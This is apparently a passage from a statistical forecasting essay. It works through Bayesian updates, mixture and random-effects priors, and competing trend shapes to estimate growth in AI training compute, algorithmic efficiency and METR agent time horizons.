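Suppose the prior on the growth rate is 0.42 ± 0.10, centred on doubling every 20 months, and the data give 1.39 ± 0.10, or doubling every six months. That standard error is close to the one implied by Epoch AI's interval for the largest models since 2018. The two precisions are equal, so the prior carries as much weight as all 12 years of data from 2010 to 2022. The posterior is 0.90 ± 0.07, or doubling every 9.2 months, with a 95% interval of 8.0 to 10.9 months.

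Neither source supports the posterior mean, which is almost five standard deviations from both the prior mean and the fitted slope. The posterior is also narrower than either source alone. The gap between the prior mean and the fitted slope is 6.9 times the standard deviation expected from the prior's spread and the slope's standard error combined. If both sources were right, a gap that large would occur less than once in 100 billion cases.

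A normal distribution has very thin tails, so the forecaster who chose this prior claimed, perhaps unintentionally, that a rate of 1.39 was practically impossible. A rate of 0.42 is just as implausible under the likelihood. The formula then gives the rate that is least implausible under the two distributions combined.

### Priors that can give way

One remedy is a mixture prior. The forecaster keeps 90% of the probability on 0.42 ± 0.10 and puts the other 10% on a wider component with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.0. The wider component represents the possibility that Moore's law is a poor guide to this quantity. This component carries as much weight as about six weeks of data.

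The update has three steps. First, the forecaster computes the density of the fitted slope, 1.39, under each component, using a normal distribution with variance s₀² + se². The density is about 1.7 × 10^−10 under the narrow component and 0.25 under the wide one. Second, the forecaster multiplies these densities by the prior weights, 0.9 and 0.1, and rescales the products to sum to one. The narrow component keeps about six billionths of the weight, and the wide component has the rest. Third, the forecaster updates each component with the conjugate formula and combines the results using the new weights. The posterior is 1.38 ± 0.10, which corresponds to a doubling time of six months.

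| Basis of the estimate | Growth rate | Doubling time (months) | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.42 | 20 | 16.6 |
| Normal prior, with data | 0.90 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Mixture prior, with data | 1.38 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Data alone | 1.39 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The mixture still behaves like the original prior when the data are close to it.

| Fitted rate | Posterior with normal prior | Posterior with mixture prior | Weight on wide component |
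|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 35% |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 98% |
| 1.39 | 0.90 | 1.38 | nearly 100% |

At a fitted rate of 0.80, the posterior standard deviation is 0.12, whereas the normal prior would still give 0.07.

A heavy-tailed prior has a similar effect without a separate component. A Student t prior with three degrees of freedom, centred on 0.42 with a scale of 0.10, gives a posterior mean of about 1.35. It pulls the estimate less strongly as the gap between the prior and the data grows, whereas a normal prior pulls more strongly.

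One drawback of these priors is that the forecaster has to choose a weight and a width for the wide component, usually with little evidence for either. The weight hardly matters here, because the conflict is so extreme that even a weight of 1% would give an estimate of 1.38. It matters more for moderate conflicts. With a weight of 10%, the wide component starts to dominate at a fitted rate of about 0.83, and with 1% at about 0.94. Near those points, a small change in the data can change the estimate a lot. Another drawback is that the prior is no longer equivalent to a fixed number of years of data, since its influence depends on the data.

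A more serious difficulty is that the forecaster still cannot tell from the mathematics which source is wrong. Suppose the forecaster trusts the prior and instead gives the fitted slope a 10% chance of having an error of 1.0, perhaps because of how someone selected the models. By symmetry, the posterior mean is 0.43, close to the prior. If the forecaster has the same doubts about both sources, the posterior has two peaks of nearly equal size, at 0.43 and 1.38. Its mean is again about 0.90, between the peaks, so the forecaster should report both peaks.

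For training compute, there is more reason to doubt the prior than the data. Moore's law describes chips, and by spending more, a developer can increase training compute faster than chips improve. This argument doesn't depend on a slope fitted to the data, so a forecaster could have made it in 2010.

The weight the mixture gives to the wide component also depends on the standard error. If yearly shocks to training compute are permanent and as large as the relationship Farmer and Lafond found for costs would suggest, 12 years of data give a standard error of 0.31 instead of 0.10. Nobody has shown that this relationship holds for training compute. But if it does, the gap is three standard deviations, the wide component gets only about 65% of the weight, and the posterior has peaks near 0.5 and 1.3.

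### When fast growth will end

The 2022 projection avoids the conflict by using the two rates one after the other. But a forecast made this way depends on when the rate changes, and years of continued fast growth are surprisingly weak evidence about that date.

We can see why by treating the three scenarios as exponential waiting times with means of 8, 12 and 18 years. In each scenario, the trend then has the same chance of ending each year, given that it hasn't ended already. This simplifies the original scenarios, which were distributions around those dates. The probability that fast growth lasts at least t years is exp(−t/mean). The trend has continued for about four and a half years since the projection.

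| Mean wait (years) | Weight in 2022 | Probability of lasting 4.5 years | Weight in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.06 |

All three scenarios made it likely that the trend would last this long, so its survival barely distinguishes between them. The first scenario would keep more than half the weight until the trend had lasted over 22 years. The median remaining wait has risen only from 6.2 years, measured from 2022, to 6.3 years, measured from 2026.

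The trend's survival would be more informative if one scenario had predicted an early end. If the mean wait until the trend ended had been two years in the first scenario, that scenario's weight would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.31. If the first scenario had instead placed the end around 2030, give or take two years, its weight would have risen to about 0.80, because the trend would have been less likely to end by now under that scenario than under the other two.

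The same four and a half years are much better evidence about the growth rate. Each year adds a new measurement of the rate, but forecasters can't observe when the trend ends until it does. A forecaster can therefore become very confident about the present rate while knowing almost as little as before about how long it will last.

Evidence about limits is more useful here. Epoch AI found that frontier language model training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year. It argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If the other sources of growth continued unchanged, annual growth in training compute would then fall from 5× to about 3.6×, and the doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 months to 6.5. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster.

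The supply of chips sets a second limit. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, compared with fivefold for training compute. Suppose that the largest run uses 5% of the world's AI chips, that total capacity grows as fast as sales, and that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The largest run would then need every AI chip in the world in about eight years if runs keep getting longer, or in just over four if they stop getting longer.

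Growth would presumably slow well before that. Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their computing power faster than the world's total has grown, and Epoch AI expects this to become harder once they hold a much larger share of the total. These arguments imply that the chance of a slowdown rises with time, whereas exponential waiting times imply that it stays constant.

### Errors shared by all the estimates

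Most AI companies no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI explicitly assumes that these estimates are unbiased in its regression on 428 notable models. But in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, and that most of its Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations.

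In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion of the announcement, the commenter Vladimir Nesov gives one public estimate. Nesov had guessed that a model in the Claude Opus 4 series initially used 3 × 10^26 operations. After the announcement, Nesov halved the estimate of the hardware, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. The original guess counted 8-bit operations and the new one assumes 16-bit arithmetic, so part of the difference may come from the units. Nesov also points out that the word "most" is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26 operations.

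How much such errors matter for the growth rate depends on whether they change over time. Suppose that

estimated log compute = true log compute + a + c × years + noise

The constant a raises or lowers the whole line. If every estimate is three times too high, the fitted growth rate is still correct, and the forecast dates shift by about 1.6 doubling times. But the fitted slope measures g + c, so an error that grows over time adds c to the estimated growth rate.

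For some models, c is probably positive. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. As algorithms improve, later models reach the same score with less compute, so the method increasingly overestimates their compute. Epoch AI recognised this problem and did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later release.

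If overestimation grew steadily from nothing to a factor of three over six years, c would be 0.18. Measured growth of 5× a year would then mean true growth of 4.2×, a modest correction that lengthens the doubling time from 5.2 months to 5.8. For measurement error to explain the whole conflict with Moore's law, c would have to be 0.97, and the estimates would be about 100,000 times too high after 12 years.

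However, a shared error limits what more data can achieve. If the forecaster's uncertainty about c has a standard deviation of s_c, the weight on the data can never exceed

s₀² / (s₀² + s_c²)

If the prior standard deviation and s_c are both 0.10, the data can get at most 50% of the weight, however many models the dataset contains and however many years it covers. With the wide component of the mixture prior, where s₀ is 1.0, the limit is 99%, so the shared error matters much less.

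Estimates of training compute could also be too low. Developers increasingly use one model to generate training data for another, and they use more compute on training after the initial stage. Epoch AI notes that the initial stage once made up 90% to 99% of training compute and that regulatory definitions often omit the newer uses. If estimates omit them too, they increasingly understate the total. Epoch AI also counts only a model's final training run as "training compute". By that definition, OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but it probably used more for the whole project, including experiments.

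Estimates of a model's training compute can differ even within one organisation. Epoch AI's table of notable models lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26 operations, while its list of models above 10^25 operations gives 6.4 × 10^25, less than a third as much. For a model near the end of the record, a correction of that size changes the slope of the fitted trend as well as its level.

A forecaster could use only models whose developers publish the model's size and amount of training data, from which compute can be calculated directly. This would remove most of the error from benchmark scores but exclude many of the largest models, and the choice of models has already changed the estimated growth rate by more than the likely measurement error. A forecaster also cannot simply use Anthropic's figures to correct the estimates for other companies. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a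 Chinese news report, describes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's view that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, outsiders may have overestimated the compute used for Claude models more than for others.

An upper limit of 10^26 for one year's models also leaves c undetermined. To estimate c, a forecaster would need exact compute figures for models released several years apart and the public estimates made when each was released.

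## Algorithmic efficiency: combining studies that disagree

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much a developer achieves with a given amount of compute. It improves when better designs, training methods or data let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Its growth rate g is the yearly fall in the logarithm of the compute needed for a fixed level of performance.

Researchers have to infer this rate indirectly, and their results differ widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of published estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A thousandfold fall in the compute needed would take 6.3 years at the slow end and 1.7 years at the fast end. Reviews of the field choose different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a rate of roughly 2-fold to 6-fold a year, while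 *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about 6-fold. A forecaster therefore has to combine several studies, and the method of combining them can matter as much as any one study. (The updates, waiting times and comparisons of methods below are illustrations.)

### How researchers estimate the rate

The most direct method is to fix a level of performance and measure how much compute successive designs need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in neural networks. They retrained later designs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, and they report that the compute required halved every 16 months.

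That figure depends on training details. Hernandez and Brown changed how the size of the training steps shrinks over time, which often raised the measured efficiency of newer designs by a factor of two to four. If the original AlexNet team had stopped training after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, with almost the same accuracy, the gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of accuracy threshold matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculate that this method's estimates of the pace could vary about tenfold between an easy threshold and a hard one. Early designs can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute than newer ones, but might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one.

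Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to the published results of many image classifiers. In simplified form, such models assume

performance = a × log(compute) + b × years + constant

The coefficient a is the improvement from each unit increase in log compute, and b is the yearly improvement at constant compute. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is b/a, the increase in log compute that would have the same effect as a year of algorithmic progress. "Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" found that the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

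Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same idea to pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with separate terms for parameter count and training data size. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

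Both regressions are weak because compute and algorithms improved together. If every later model had both more compute and better algorithms, the data would fit a large a as well as a large b. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also point out that naively extrapolating their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, although their data include no direct observation of even a 10,000-fold gain.

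Prices offer a more recent measure. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the cost of running models on standard tests from April 2024 to November 2025. They looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. After adjusting for falling hardware costs, they found that the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

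This estimate uses 35 price points from models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. The same regression on all 72 open-weight price points gives a factor of 0.85, so prices rose slightly after the hardware adjustment. The selected models are more relevant to someone who wants the cheapest way to reach a score, and a mathematics test gives a similar figure for them, 3.28. But the estimate depends so much on this selection that it deserves less confidence than its interval suggests. The regression also treats each change in a model's price as an independent observation, which is the same problem as with near-duplicate graphics processors.

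The hardware adjustment adds a smaller uncertainty. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fell by 30% a year, which is a 43% gain in performance per dollar, but the Epoch AI figure they cite is a 30% gain. Using that figure would raise the algorithmic rate from 1.17 a year to 1.26.

Experiments can avoid the problem of compute and algorithms improving together. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old and new designs at several sizes. They compared the LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, with its replacement, the transformer. At the smallest scale, a modern transformer needed 6.28 times less compute than an LSTM. At a harder target it needed 26 times less, so the gain grows with compute.

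Extrapolated to the largest training runs, the changes they studied account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 0.80 a year. Changes whose benefit depends on scale, mainly the switch to transformers, contribute a factor of 2,700. The other changes contribute a factor of 2.6, or only 0.09 a year.

The newest of these training-side estimates comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. It estimated a by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of one generation share a training recipe. The average a was 0.168. At constant compute, capability among leading models rose by 0.297 a year, so the rate is 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 in natural log units, or about 6-fold a year. Estimates of a differ so much between Llama generations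 that the full range for the rate is 1-fold to 50-fold a year.

| Quantity | Growth rate g | Halving time | Interval for the halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 0.52 | 16 months | |
| Compute for a given ImageNet accuracy | 0.92 | 9 months | 4 to 25 months |
| Compute for pretraining, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months |
| Inference price net of hardware, 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 7.1 months | 4.4 to 19 months (90%) |
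| Retraining experiments, full gain | 0.80 | 10 months | |
| Retraining experiments, scale-independent part | 0.09 | about 8 years | |
| Compute for a given capability across benchmarks | 1.77 | 4.7 months | 2 months to never |

The last estimate also depends on outsiders' figures for training compute. If those figures are increasingly too high for recent models, as they may have been for some Claude models, algorithmic progress is faster than estimated.

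### Updating the 16-month estimate

Suppose a forecaster starts with the 16-month halving time and then reads the 2024 pretraining study. Published intervals for halving times are roughly symmetric on a log scale, so the conjugate formula is easiest to apply to the logarithm of the halving time.

The prior is centered on a halving time of 16 months (ln 16 = 2.77), and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale gives a 95% range of about 7 to 35 months. The 0.4 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. If the change to the training steps had inflated the 44-fold gain by a factor of four, the true halving time would have been about 24 months, which is 0.4 higher on the log scale.

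For the data, ln 8.4 is 2.13, and the published interval implies a standard error of

ln(14.3/4.5) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.295

The precisions are 1/0.4² = 6.25 for the prior and 1/0.295² = 11.5 for the data, so the data get 65% of the weight. The posterior mean is 2.77 − 0.65 × (2.77 − 2.13) = 2.35, which corresponds to a halving time of 10.5 months. The 95% interval is 6.6 to 17 months. A thousandfold fall in the compute needed would take 13.3 years under the prior, 7.0 under the data and 8.8 under the posterior.

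The pretraining data cover 11 years, and the prior is 54% as precise as the data. If shocks are permanent, the prior is equivalent to about 6 years of data, and the data would have to cover 54 years to get 90% of the weight. If noise around the trend is independent, the prior is equivalent to about 9 years of data, and the data would have to cover 19 years to get 90% of the weight.

These results use the published interval without adjustment. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of their statistical model, and the ten best versions together gave a median of 7.8 months with a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. That interval implies a standard error of 0.63, which gives the data only 29% of the weight and makes the posterior halving time 13 months. Allowing for uncertainty about the statistical model adds two and a half months to the estimate, even though the central figure from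 the data is slightly lower.

A wider prior has the opposite effect. Treating Erdil and Besiroglu's tenfold variation between thresholds as a 95% range implies a prior standard deviation of 0.59. Combining this prior with the original standard error gives a halving time of 9.6 months.

### Are the two estimates independent?

The formula also assumes that the prior and the data come from separate evidence, which is true in some ways. Hernandez and Brown retrained image classifiers, while Ho and colleagues fitted a regression to results from language models. The studies used different tests and mostly different designs.

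But both studies cover 2012 to 2019, when vision and language researchers shared many ideas, such as normalising the signals inside a network. An unusually productive period for the whole field would have raised both estimates, so a forecaster who wants the long-run rate should treat such a period as a shared shock.

If the errors of the two estimates have a correlation ρ, the best weight on the data is

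(s₀² − ρ s₀ se) / (s₀² + se² − 2ρ s₀ se)

With a correlation of 0.5, this weight rises from 65% to 78%, and the halving time falls from 10.5 months to 9.7. The standard deviation is 0.28, hardly lower than the 0.295 from the data alone, so the older study adds almost no certainty, although it still moves the estimate. Nobody has measured the correlation, so a forecaster has to choose it by judgement.

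The ImageNet estimate of 9 months would be a worse choice to combine with this prior. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded reimplemented models, so the training runs differ from those of Hernandez and Brown, but many of the underlying designs and most of the years are the same. The pretraining study also uses much the same method as Erdil and Besiroglu and shares two authors with their study. If that method credits algorithms with gains that came from compute, both estimates of algorithmic progress will be too high, and averaging them will not correct the error.

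### A pool with fixed weights

In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli combined four of these estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper needs the rate at which AI systems become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. The inference-price estimate measures this most directly, so Tadepalli gives it a weight of 1/2. The pretraining estimate, the ImageNet estimate and the scale-independent part of the retraining estimate each get 1/6. They measure training instead, but cover about a decade and count compute directly. The pooled rate is

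1/2 × 1.17 + 1/6 × (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09) = 0.92

The paper represents uncertainty about the rate with a lognormal distribution whose median is 0.92. Its standard deviation on the log scale is 0.40, the weighted average of the four sources' standard deviations. These are 0.45 for inference prices, 0.30 for pretraining, 0.47 for ImageNet and 0.30 for the scale-independent estimate. The last has no published interval, so Tadepalli uses the pretraining study's value. The resulting 95% range for the rate is 0.42 to 2.02.

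Tadepalli had a good reason for rejecting a log-linear pool, which multiplies each chosen weight by the source's precision. The scale-independent estimate's precision is borrowed, so a made-up number would have helped determine that estimate's influence. The log-linear pool would have given a median of about 0.54, mostly because the lowest estimate would have received 27% of the weight instead of 17%, and also because averaging logarithms gives more influence to a very low value.

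However, the pool's uncertainty doesn't include disagreement between the sources. If all four had found a rate of 0.92, the standard deviation would still have been 0.40. Adding the 0.09 estimate, which differs from the other three by a factor of ten, even lowers the standard deviation slightly, from 0.42 to 0.40, because the standard deviation borrowed for it is smaller than the average of the other three.

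The pooled rate also depends heavily on which models are included in the price data. Estimating the inference rate from all open-weight price points would lower the pooled rate from 0.92 to 0.25. This comparison is extreme because the wider sample includes models that weren't designed to answer science questions cheaply, but it shows how much the pooled rate depends on one short series.

### Letting disagreement widen the answer

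A random-effects model treats disagreement between studies as evidence. It is a hierarchical model of the kind that pooled growth rates across technologies, but with studies in place of technologies. Let yⱼ be the logarithm of the rate that study j reports:

yⱼ = θⱼ + sampling error with standard deviation sⱼ

θⱼ = μ + study difference with standard deviation τ

Here θⱼ is the rate (in logs) that study j would find with unlimited data. It can differ from the overall average μ because studies use different tests, periods and methods. If τ is known and the prior on μ is flat, the posterior mean of μ is a weighted average of the reported rates, in which study j has a weight proportional to

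1 / (sⱼ² + τ²)

When τ is zero, this is ordinary precision weighting. When τ is large, all studies count almost equally, however precise they are. The variance of the average is one divided by the sum of these terms, so with J studies it cannot fall below τ²/J. More data within each study cannot lower that limit, just as data on more graphics processors from the same years could not replace a longer record.

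The model also has to estimate τ, which needs a prior because four studies contain little information about it. This calculation uses the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A τ of 0.5 means that studies typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.6, and the prior gives a τ above 1 only a 5% chance.

The next table compares three methods with and without the 0.09 estimate. Precision weighting uses only the sources' intervals, not Tadepalli's chosen weights. The random-effects ranges describe the average rate across studies.

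| Method | Rate without the 0.09 estimate | Rate with it | Years to a thousandfold fall, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's pool | 1.08 (0.47 to 2.5) | 0.92 (0.42 to 2.0) | 6.4 and 7.5 |
| Precision weighting | 1.01 (0.66 to 1.6) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.61) | 6.8 and 16 |
| Random effects | 1.02 (0.57 to 1.8) | 0.53 (0.20 to 1.4) | 6.8 and 13 |

Without the 0.09 estimate, the choice of pooling method hardly matters. The other three studies agree more closely than their intervals would suggest, and the estimate of τ is only about 0.2. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the three share a method.

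With the 0.09 estimate, precision weighting gives the worst result. Its interval is the narrowest in the table, yet it excludes all four reported rates. The random-effects estimate of τ rises to about 0.9, and the upper end of the random-effects interval becomes seven times the lower end, instead of about three times. A forecaster who needs the rate for a new measure of efficiency faces even more uncertainty, because that rate would also differ from the average. Its 95% range is about 0.07 to 4, so the four studies would be almost useless for predicting it.

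Logarithms of rates can't cover the full range of the cross-benchmark estimate, because the bottom of that range, 1-fold a year, is a growth rate of zero, and zero has no logarithm. On the original scale, the range is roughly 0 to 3.9. Giving this estimate an equal share of the half of the weight that Tadepalli assigns to training estimates would raise the pooled rate from 0.92 to 1.06.

### Does the 0.09 estimate measure the same quantity?

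A random-effects model assumes that the studies are exchangeable, just as partial pooling assumes that technologies are. The 0.09 estimate violates this assumption because it excludes gains from any change whose benefit depends on scale, while the other studies count those gains too. Anyone who knew about this difference would have expected this estimate to be lower than the others.

There is a case for using it anyway, because Tadepalli's scenario holds computing hardware fixed. Part of the measured gain since 2012 came from developers moving to larger training runs, where transformers have a bigger advantage, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing.

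But scale-dependent inventions would still bring some benefit if compute were fixed. A laboratory that invented the transformer when it already had a very large cluster would immediately get the full benefit available at that scale. The scale-independent estimate of 0.09 leaves this benefit out. Even at the smallest scale in the retraining experiments, the 6.28-fold gain from LSTM to modern transformer comes to 0.17 a year over 11 years, nearly twice that estimate. So 0.09 looks more like a lower limit than a central estimate, even with fixed compute.

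The retraining study's full rate, 0.80 a year, is much closer to what the other studies measure. If it replaces 0.09, all three methods give a rate between 0.93 and 1.04, and a thousandfold fall takes between 6.7 and 7.4 years. Most of the apparent conflict between the four studies therefore comes from a difference in definition, and widening the interval is a poor way to handle it. It is better to decide first which gains count, then use random effects for the remaining disagreement.

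Even the full rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the gap widens with scale. It doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers, because the mixture of experts saves the same factor of about two at every size. A fast rate measured against an old design therefore doesn't guarantee any further savings against current ones.

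The rate can also differ between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it studied. It also finds that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for a given capability. With such gaps, the measured rate may change simply because a different company takes the lead.

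### How much the rate matters

Tadepalli uses the pooled rate to study a self-sustaining software acceleration, in which AI systems improve AI research faster and faster while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. In the paper's model, this requires AI systems to take over research tasks quickly enough and efficiency to grow faster than the past growth rate of research effort, which Tadepalli estimates at about 0.86 a year.

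The pooled rate of 0.92 is barely above that threshold, so moderate changes in it have large effects. The paper draws all its inputs at random from their assumed distributions 200,000 times. The acceleration occurs in 49% of draws. It never occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% figure results from the chosen input distributions and should not be read as the probability of the acceleration.

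The paper also calculates that knowing the efficiency rate exactly would remove, on average, 45% of the variance in the outcome. Knowing all five of the other inputs exactly would remove 24%, and the remaining 31% comes from interactions between the efficiency rate and the others.

The results depend heavily on whether the 0.09 estimate is included. Under Tadepalli's pool, the chance that the rate exceeds 0.86 is 57% with the estimate and 71% without it. Under the random-effects model, the chance that the average rate exceeds 0.86 is about 15% with the estimate and 73% without it. The two methods therefore differ by only two percentage points without the estimate but by more than 40 with it.

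## Time horizons of AI agents: when several trend shapes fit equally well

Studies of algorithmic efficiency disagree partly because they measure different things. Forecasters of AI time horizons mostly share one dataset, METR's, and disagree about which curve to draw through it. An exponential, an accelerating curve and one that levels off can all pass close to the same points, yet they imply very different dates. Choosing between them requires a prior as well, and new data may take years to outweigh it. (The invented priors and curves below, with everything calculated from them, are illustrations. So are waiting times and conversions not credited to a source.)

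### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times skilled professionals take when they complete it successfully. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

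The calculation has two stages. The first fits a curve to each AI model's successes and failures. A research note that Alexander Barry wrote for METR gives the formula, which is equivalent to

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length, β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since the probability is one half when t = h. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

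The second stage fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against the models' release dates, and the slope of that line is the growth rate g. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the first stage does not use release dates, so the exponential pattern comes from the data and not from how METR estimates each horizon.

### Doubling times and the current series

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR has measured human times for only five of those 31. The table compares doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

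| Models released | Old suite | New suite | Growth rate on new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 | 1.29 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) | 1.93 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 2.86 |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the full-period figure for the new suite uses their old estimates. The trend since 2023 is steeper on the new suite mainly because estimates fell for models at the start of that period and rose for models at the end. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. This source of error affects all the models, so testing more models on the same tasks would not reduce it.

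The suite soon became too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The May 2026 version of METR's dashboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, ends with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warns there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

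METR's November 2026 assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now have a time horizon of about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that called for judgement, and METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

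### Four shapes that fit the same record

METR's second stage treats each horizon as if it were known exactly and considers one shape at a time. Jonas Moss, whose work Nguyen and Fithian list among the statistical critiques of METR's chart, instead fitted everything in one Bayesian model. It comes from item-response theory, which exam boards use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions together:

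log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

difficulty = constant + slope × ln(human time) + task difference

ability = trend at the release date + model difference

Discrimination is how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones. The task difference allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

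Moss tried four shapes for the trend in ability. A straight line means the time horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic and a power law can curve up or down, but both accelerated when fitted to these data. The fourth levels off.

The four trend shapes fitted the record almost equally well. Their Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted success probabilities, was 0.067 in every case. Their leave-one-out scores, which add up the log probability that a statistical model gives to each result when that result is held back, differed by at most about six points. Leave-one-out scores are a weak test of the trend's shape, however, because an AI model's other results still determine its estimated ability, whichever curve is used. A harder test would hold back all the newest AI models and predict their results from the older ones.

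The forecasts diverge widely. The straight line and the two accelerating curves eventually pass any threshold, but the levelling-off curve almost never reaches a horizon of even one month. Someone who gives the two accelerating curves equal weight would expect, on average, the 80% horizon to reach 125 years of work around April 2031.

Moss let two AI coding assistants, Codex and Claude Code, choose all the priors and thought the results looked reasonable. This is probably harmless for priors on the difficulty of tasks that many models have attempted. Priors on the trend's curvature or ceiling deserve more care because the data provide little information about either.

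METR staff objected that Moss had left out the models from 2019 to 2023. They expected only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the longer record well. When Moss added these models, the scores differed by even less, at most about three points. But the longer trend also has a bend that none of the four smooth shapes follows well, and Moss did not fit a line with a bend.

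The other dispute was about 80% horizons. Moss distinguished between an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length and an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first definition gives about 21 minutes and the second 0.8 minutes, while METR had originally reported about 15 minutes. Moss thought METR was roughly computing the first. METR staff replied that their curve includes every task of a given length, hard or easy, and so comes closer to the second.

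A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model whose 80% horizons were about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's model was treating errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Moss agreed that this could explain the gap, but thought that with the public data any correction would depend mostly on the prior. The choice of definition moves the forecast above by only ten months, from April 2031 to June 2030, because a large difference in level amounts to just a few doublings.

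### A prior on the rate and a prior over shapes

A forecaster who has settled on exponential growth needs a prior only for the growth rate g, and the conjugate formula applies. If the forecaster is still considering several trend shapes, they also need a prior probability for each shape. Data shift the estimate of g and the shape probabilities at very different speeds.

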